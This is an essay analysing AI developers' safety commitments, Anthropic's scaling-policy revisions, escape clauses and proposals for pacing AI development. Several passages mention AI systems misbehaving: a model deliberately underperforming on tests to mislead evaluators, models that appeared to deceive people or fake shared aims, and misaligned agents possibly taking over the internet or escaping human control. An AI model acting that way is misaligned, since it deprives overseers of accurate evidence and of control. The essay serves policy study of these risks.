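Tests of dangerous abilities often come back inconclusive, and whether safeguards apply then depends on who has the burden of proof. The safeguards go on, or stay on, if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

Anthropic has put this burden on itself since 2024, when its policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The current version recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Developers can best supply the evidence because they have the models, the test results and the staff. They also gain the most from lifting a safeguard, which is a reason to ask them for more than an assurance.

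Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability can take a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent attempts with no successes, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. Under METR's template, testers also have to make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the weights would make, including retraining the model for the task and giving it the best available tools. A model that deliberately does badly on tests could still mislead them.

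The policies differ more over who judges the argument. Under METR's template, an internal committee and an outside organisation decide together which abilities the developer has ruled out. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only in some cases, such as when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but they can't overrule the decision.

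Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should probably ultimately decide which arguments are good enough, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The case for an outside decision is especially strong when a company wants to lift a safeguard. Customers will complain if the company wrongly keeps a safeguard, but if it wrongly removes one, there may be no complaint until someone has used the model to do harm.

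## Whether a commitment holds when its condition is met

A well-chosen trigger is useful only if the developer acts on it. We have assumed so far that it will. But the developer commits years in advance, and if it halts when the condition is met, it could lose customers and its lead over rivals.

### Why promises get harder to keep

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce may no longer be the best to follow once the date arrives. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it won't pay for flood defences. If people build anyway, the government will prefer protecting their houses to letting them flood, so people who foresee this ignore the announcement.

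Suppose a developer promises to halt if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The promise is worth 15 to the developer because regulators, customers and recruits trust it more. There is a 20% chance it will have to halt. Halting would cost 40 but spare it 10 in expected liability and damage to its reputation, for a net cost of 30. On average, making the promise and keeping it is worth 15 − (20% × 30) = 9. But if the developer does have to halt, it has already received the 15 and can save 30 by breaking the promise.

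People who understand this won't believe the promise unless the developer would lose more than 30 by breaking it. A penalty of 35 would therefore make the developer better off, because the developer would keep the promise, never incur the penalty, and gain their trust. This gives a developer that intends to keep its promise a reason to want someone else to enforce it.

A developer can also abandon a promise for the better reason that it has learned the promise was a mistake. Outsiders often can't tell which reason was decisive.

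### Rules and discretion

If knowledge is still improving, a rule based on early forecasts may turn out to be wrong. A developer that is allowed to decide later can use better knowledge, but it can also decide in its own favour.

Suppose protection costs 10 and the possible loss is 100. When the trigger fires, everyone learns whether the probability of the loss is 30% or 2%, which were equally likely beforehand.

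| Who decides | What they do | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: a fixed rule applies | Always protect | 10 |
| Someone who counts the whole loss | Protect only at 30% | 6 |
| A developer that bears a quarter of the loss | Never protect | 16 |

The developer never protects because its own cost-loss ratio is 10/25, or 40%. The fixed rule wastes money when the danger is small but is still better than leaving the decision to this developer.

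That changes if the rule specifies the wrong safeguard. If the safeguard prevents only half the loss, the rule costs 10 + (50% × 16) = 18 on average, which is worse than leaving the decision to the developer. The rule is better only if the safeguard prevents at least 62.5% of the loss. Fixed rules therefore suit dangers that developers already understand fairly well, such as users asking for help with known biological weapons. For models several generations away, it is probably better to settle in advance who will decide and what evidence they need.

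### How rivals change the calculation

Suppose a developer would lose 40 by halting alone, mostly because it would give up its lead, but only 10 if its rivals halted too. If halting would prevent a harm of 100, the developer should halt alone only if the probability of that harm is above 40%, but should join a general halt if it is above 10%. At 25%, every developer would favour halting together, but none would halt alone.

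Halting alone may also prevent less of the loss, because rivals can still build equally dangerous models. If it prevents half the loss, the threshold rises to 40/50, or 80%. If it prevents 40% or less, no forecast could justify halting.

Whether developers can solve this by promising to match each other depends on what they gain from a lead. Suppose two developers each add 12.5 percentage points to the risk, and each would suffer the whole loss of 100. The table shows the expected loss for one of them.

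| | Rival halts | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | 10 | 52.5 |
| Developer carries on | 12.5, minus the value of the lead | 25 |

If the lead is worth nothing, each developer will halt as long as it is sure the other will. In that case, a promise to halt if the other does is enough, provided each can see what the other is doing. If the lead is worth more than 2.5, each does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, so somebody has to enforce the halt.

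Based on these numbers, a developer can reasonably argue against acting alone, but the figure of 40 is the developer's own estimate. OpenAI paused some of its training on its own in August 2026 and still released its most capable model in early September, so short halts may set companies back less than they fear.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented case of a company revising its commitments. It has had nine versions in under three years.

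| Version | Main change to the commitments |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It may also lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | It no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | It narrows the insider threats that its security must withstand |
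| 3.0, February 2026 | It drops the general promise to halt and rewrites the policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It adds that it may still pause in cases the policy doesn't cover |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that helps govern the company can demand outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 2026 | It redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It redefines the threshold for automated research and lets fewer staff see unredacted risk reports |

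Not every change weakened the policy. The version 3.3 threshold covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, while version 3.0 covered only far more harmful ones. But to meet the threshold, a model now has to replace scarce world-class experts, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Until then, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop state attackers became a recommendation that it can't commit to following alone.

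In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards, which it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a public roadmap of goals, and it reports on its progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the trust have to approve the report.

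An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do about competitors once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as needed to match their safeguards.
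- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

That leaves out a close race against at least one company whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell which scenario applies.

### The case for the rewrite

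Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

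Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessments of risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have obliged the company to slow down or stop, so people were under great pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects honest reports to be easier to write when nothing so drastic depends on them.

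A drawback of conditional commitments is that a promise to halt after a bad test result gives the people who run the tests a reason to avoid bad results. The company could remove that consequence, or it could instead have someone outside the company interpret the results.

Karnofsky also argues that commitments work best when the goal is ambitious but achievable. The promise to resist jailbreaks got many teams to cooperate on work that might otherwise have stalled. The next level, which people understood to require protection against state-backed attackers, didn't have this effect. Karnofsky saw no way to reach it within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be the same. Staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

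Karnofsky also doesn't think a company should stop alone as soon as it can't rule out a danger. Other people wouldn't yet be convinced, so the company would look alarmist, and some competitors would treat its pause as an opportunity. In the game above, these are the competitors for whom the lead is worth more than 2.5.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise to pause. The policy always allowed revisions, and Anthropic had put an escape clause in a footnote. But Williams and Freund report that many people had taken the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

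I don't think the footnote disposes of the complaint.

The footnote settles what Anthropic was formally bound to do, but people trusted the promise because they believed it was firm. Anthropic loosened it as the higher thresholds came closer, which is what time inconsistency predicts.

What Anthropic had learned since 2023 explains only part of the change. The ambiguity of the tests was largely new information. But Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time by February 2026. He had also doubted from early on that a company could protect its weights from states if progress was very fast. To that extent, a leading supporter of the original promise never expected a company to keep it in that case.

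Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the policy before it reached the higher thresholds and for explaining why. Karnofsky argues that using the escape clause at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. They later became more positive, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise nobody will keep. They value the risk reports, which also cover models Anthropic uses only internally. But they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for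 its safety goals.

### Escape clauses at other companies

Other developers have written similar exceptions into their commitments. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Two companies with this clause couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other.

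Google DeepMind's clause in the February 2025 version of its framework was looser than OpenAI's. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't set conditions for using the clause as OpenAI did, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it had used the clause properly.

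### Anthropic reaches a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic reached its threshold for automated research. An expected doubling in the pace of AI progress is enough to meet that threshold, and early that month the company had warned investors that this might be imminent. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the company also admitted it had noticed such an acceleration in the past only after it occurred, and said it might rewrite the policy.

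On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

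Anthropic may have been late to announce that its models had crossed its early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, almost four months before the announcement.

Under version 3.4, reaching this threshold doesn't require a halt. Anthropic itself plans to research much stronger security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish risk reports. It promises to delay only in the situations described in the appendix. It probably can't show that no competitor is close behind.

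Anthropic slowed down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

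These steps went further than many people expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's first filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

The delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose how long to delay, and six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. The old policy might not have required a halt yet either, since Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model meets the threshold. Anthropic had at least not moved the threshold after reaching it, since it still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

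### Asking what people would have promised in 2020

One proposal for noticing thresholds that shift gradually is to use "retroactive" if-then commitments, which means working out what developers would have promised a few years ago and checking whether they would now have to act on it. In 2020, a developer might have promised to pause if a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. Under this proposal, companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and the companies have put them in place.

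The proposal is vulnerable to hindsight, because its supporters can pick imaginary past promises that would now apply and forget others that would have been needless. For example, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence that misuse had occurred. A promise from that period to halt once models could write convincing text would have stopped the field over a fairly modest danger. Requiring researchers to agree before a pause ends could also make it last indefinitely.

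A company that changes a threshold could test the change by publishing what the old version would require today and what evidence changed its mind. Anthropic could do this quite well for its 2023 threshold on self-copying models, because it later concluded that the abilities it had described didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. It would have more trouble with its abandoned commitment to security that can withstand state attackers at the higher levels. It has argued that meeting this standard is impractical for one company acting alone, which doesn't show that the danger is smaller than it thought.

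### Making promises costlier to break

Publishing a commitment makes it embarrassing to break, which seems to work for modest goals with deadlines. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that by January 2027 its own methods would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with almost five months of bounty results. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, and embarrassment is a weak deterrent when keeping a promise would mean losing the lead to a competitor.

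Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to assess itself too favorably. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Without that review, readers would have had little basis for challenging this conclusion. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They could notice a missed threshold sooner than a reviewer who reads a report months later, but they can't make the company stop.

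Laws can impose penalties, though existing ones are limited. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a fine of up to $1 million. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November. The law also lets a developer replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so the state may not be able to enforce the company's voluntary policy.

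*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California announced proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A power to order a shutdown would address both problems in this section. A developer could not exempt itself when halting became expensive. Every developer subject to the order would also have to halt, which would bring the cost of acting closer to 10 than to 40, though companies outside the state's reach could continue.

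Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the speed of development. Amodei wants states to be able to set stricter rules, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they comply with the legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because companies' incentives don't match the public's. For instance, a company can't pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets.

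Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. A promise that rivals make together to a government is probably harder to abandon than one a company makes alone, but that still depends on the government caring whether they keep it.

Legislators will find it hard to write thresholds that stay sensible for long, and a law is slower to correct than a company policy. They could instead regulate how companies change their commitments. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. A law could let companies strengthen a safeguard immediately but require six months' notice before weakening one, and let an outside body waive the delay if the evidence had changed. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have needed a waiver from that body to narrow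 its security standard eight days before activating it in May 2025.

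## Slowing development to gain time for safeguards

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards have time to catch up. Unlike a hurricane, a dangerous AI model arrives only if someone builds it, so developers can delay the event they are preparing for.

### What a slowdown gains

In an earlier example, developers were forecast to cross a capability threshold at month 18, with a standard deviation of six months, and the safeguard took nine months to build. The developer had to start building it by month 1.3 to keep the chance of being late at 10%. If every developer halts capability development for twelve months, the expected crossing moves to month 30 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the developer can start as late as month 13.3 with the same 10% chance of being late.

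Suppose the developer instead works at half speed from today. The expected crossing moves to month 36, but the standard deviation doubles to twelve months, because the same error in estimating the remaining progress now shifts the crossing by twice as many months. The latest safe start is 36 − 9 − 15.4, or month 11.6. Half speed delays the expected crossing by 18 months but gives the developer only about ten more months before it must start on the safeguard.

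A slowdown can also improve forecasts. At half speed, a year brings as much progress as six months did before. If forecasters' errors come mainly from misjudging progress, their year-ahead forecasts should become about as good as their six-month forecasts were. In the invented table of warnings, a year-ahead forecast would go from not worth using to about a quarter as valuable as a perfect one. A complete halt may help less, since much of the evidence comes from new models.

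Slowing development delays whatever good the models would have done and lets any rival who keeps going catch up or pull further ahead. Work on safeguards also has to continue at full speed. If a company slows its security team along with everything else, the time needed to build safeguards also doubles, and the latest safe start moves only from month 1.3 to month 2.6.

### Gan's model of a paced company

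The most detailed analysis of this trade-off is *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. The paper models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the model leaves out misuse.

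A company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research moves the company along a scale F from 0 to 1, and goes faster as models get better at doing research themselves. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects people from later models as well as the current one. The danger per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

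Here h is the danger of operating a model for a month, and k is the danger of each step forward, since a stronger model has unknown properties. Adding 0.69 to S halves both. Summing λ over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In this model, a slowdown without useful safety research makes things worse. Suppose development takes ten months, operating the models adds 0.01 to H each month, and the development steps add 0.1 in all. H is then 0.2. At half speed, the same steps take twenty months and H rises to 0.3. If people use the extra time to halve the average danger, H falls to 0.15. Slowing down alone raises H partly because the model assumes that a step is equally dangerous however carefully a company takes it.

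A regulator promises to keep λ under a ceiling and to delay no level of capability by more than a given number of months, because a rival could overtake the company in the meantime. The regulator has to commit to both limits without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan asks how low that productivity can be before no rule can meet both limits.

### What the scenario implies

In Gan's numerical scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The ceiling on danger is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would typically come within a couple of weeks.

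That is 57 times the ceiling, so S has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month and reach 4.05 in 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 plus a year of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and the regulator would have to give up one of the promises.

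The 17.2 months leave no computing power for development, so Gan also constructs a plan that could work. For the first year, the company does only safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow its original development path using an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research until month 30. This plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that limit, called the productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

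Customers would get nothing for two and a half years. Over five years they would lose 13% of the value of the company's services. The loss is that small mainly because the services are worth far more in the later years. A regulator with better evidence could ask for less. If it could rule out productivity below the level Gan assumes, customers could lose as little as 4.1% under a plan of this kind.

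These inputs are all estimates or assumptions rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year of permissible delay and the number of companies. Gan chose others, such as an even split between the danger of operating models and the danger of each step. The whole calculation depends on the productivity of safety research, which is derived from the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of outside risk assessment would cut the 75% to 40%. Gan treats that system as a twelve-month pause and calculates that, to produce this improvement, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

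Many people would assume a full-speed risk below 75%. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change the required productivity in the paper, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25%, the final model would exceed the ceiling about 12-fold, and the minimum time for safety research would fall from 17.2 months to about 10.5.

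The scenario is more useful for showing which facts matter than for its 8% figure. Two such facts are how much a month of safety research achieves and whether what researchers learn from today's models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, Gan's plan no longer works, even if research is as productive as assumed.

### Pausing early or late

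A company that can pause only once has to decide when. The benefit of a month's pause is the knowledge gained multiplied by the danger still ahead, and the drawback is the danger of operating the current model for another month. At the start of Gan's scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, the benefit is 0.086 × 1.386 = 0.119 and the drawback is 0.002. By month 16, the drawback is larger than the benefit because the current model is already dangerous and little danger remains ahead.

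A twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and a pause that starts later does no better.

Safety research might become more productive later, when stronger models are available to study and to help with the work, but waiting for them leaves earlier dangers unaddressed. Under Gan's condition, a later pause is better only if the extra protection it provides afterwards outweighs the protection lost while waiting plus any added danger from pausing with a stronger model. If productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause is about month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. If only one of these assumptions holds, waiting gains almost nothing.

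In the version where late research is better and early knowledge fades, a monthly risk ceiling of 0.15 allows the pause to start only between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses give too little lasting protection, and later ones begin after the company has broken the ceiling. A company would need to know its position far more precisely than any AI forecast has yet allowed to hit a window of just over two months. That seems a good reason to pause early, even if a perfectly timed late pause would be slightly better.

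### Speed limits that adapt

An adaptive speed limit changes the permitted pace of development as people learn more about a technology's dangers. According to Gan, a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo shows that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, where the worst case is that information about the dangers arrives in the least helpful way.

Nobody knows how the information will arrive, and Gans disagreed with Acemoglu and Lensman about this. A rule that works under either view is attractive because a regulator wouldn't have to decide who is right. The regulator would still need evidence that companies can't easily distort.

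### Waiting periods before a model can help build the next

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown makes sense now, although it didn't in 2023. Models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so nobody could say what they would do with extra time. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would now greatly reduce the risk. The September essay also warns that within 6–12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

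November's second essay announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. In it, Amodei proposes a law that would set this wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it substantially, which would make the wait a simple adaptive speed limit. Anthropic's own wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

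Waiting to use a new model delays progress by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast, a wait of w days delays progress by w(1 − 1/r) days. With r = 1.2, a 14-day wait delays progress by a little over two days, and repeating it for six generations of models adds up to a two-week delay. With r = 2, the total is six weeks.

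Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. A proposed law requiring a wait of 60–90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but even the 60–90 day wait would gain less than half a year.

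A waiting period has the advantage of needing no forecast, because it starts when training ends, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. An evaluator inside the company could check which models researchers are using. But the company decides whether a model "advances the frontier", and could split a large advance into several that seem too small to count. It could also use a model for research before declaring its training finished.

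Fourteen days is enough to run some tests and fix simple faults before a company relies on a new model. Ninety days is about as long as OpenAI spent securing its training environments between July and October. Anthropic needed at least seven months for its ASL-3 safeguards, much longer than either period. A waiting period therefore suits the final testing and rollout of safeguards a company has already mostly built.

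### A cap on monthly risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways to pace a company, which Gan summarises:

- a temporary pause in improving capabilities, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a lag, for example nine months, before companies can use a new model for AI research;
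- a cap on the existential risk each company creates, for example 1% a month, with outside assessors judging whether it has complied.

The cap looks closest to what a regulator wants, because it limits the danger itself. But a company can then develop only as fast as safety research allows, so the delay is hard to predict. In Gan's scenario, a slightly looser cap leads to a delay of a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

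A cap of 1% a month also lets a lot of risk build up over time. If three companies each used their full allowance for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. Gan suggests that a limit on total risk would control this directly.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody can observe the risk. METR had unusually good access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is much easier to assess than the monthly chance of losing control. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the assessment was published. An assessor asked to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk would have to rely on judgement, and a company could look for assessors whose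 judgement it liked.

A cap could warn early if assessors applied it to models a company plans to build. If they wait until a model exists, the warning can come too late. In Gan's scenario, a company developing at full speed exceeds the cap only in month 13, five months before the scenario ends. The danger then rises so fast that the company has to slow down sharply while it catches up on safety research.

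### Limits on research computing power, and an early pause

The AI Futures Project now prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Lifland goes further and recommends pausing that research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed, US companies would resume the research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

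An immediate pause needs no trigger, because its supporters think existing evidence already justifies it. It could last long enough for any safeguard to be built. The hard decision is when to end it. Lifland would continue it until people know "with high confidence" how to build existentially dangerous AI safely. Unless someone specifies what evidence would show this, a pause could last indefinitely or end when governments lose patience.

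Computing power is easier to observe than risk, but companies could relabel capability research as something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to withstand this. It errs toward counting harmless work as capability research, so that less of the work that speeds up AI escapes the limit, and it exempts anything that uses very little computing power. Safety research remains a weak point because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more useful.

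Outsiders need data from the companies to check compliance with any such limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate computing power, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their AI agents. Anthropic has released its own figures and plans to let independent evaluators monitor metrics of this kind.

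A limit on computing power sets the pace of development, but its effect on the danger depends on whether safety research works. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares that slow development by a year considerably lower the chance of catastrophe if the research works. If it achieves nothing, they raise the chance by about five percentage points, because people spend longer exposed to dangerous models.

### Limits based on perplexity

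OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on a different measure, perplexity (another way of expressing pretraining loss), along with other measurements. He wants developers to agree not to cross these limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as finding a successor to the current method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

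GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it before a model has learned to use tools or hide its abilities, and they don't have to know which danger to test for. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a much better trigger than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

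The amount of warning depends on the pace of progress. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the rate METR's researchers estimated for 2026, but would have taken almost three years at the rate before the acceleration. To have a seven-month safeguard ready by 0.70 at the 2026 rate, a developer would have to start at about 0.79, which OpenAI has already passed. If a developer started later, a limit that actually stops training would still protect people, but the developer would have to hold its model back until it finished the safeguard.

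Loss per token also can't be compared directly between companies that divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.81. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was easy.

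### Kaplan's reply to Pachocki

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a loss limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

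Kaplan's second objection is that companies could raise a model's loss without making it weaker, for instance by changing how they train it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would assign zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game. That may be true when distortions are accidental, but a shared limit would give companies a reason to distort the measure deliberately.

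The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks during this training, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Companies could also find better training methods while the limit was in place, and then advance suddenly once it was lifted.

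If evidence from open-weight models carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. That is 52% of the usual pace (95% range 35–75%).

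In the example at the start of this section, halving the speed of development gained about ten months, which is enough to matter for most safeguards. The true gain would probably be smaller. Companies in Ivanov's data were still free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would put that effort into other methods.

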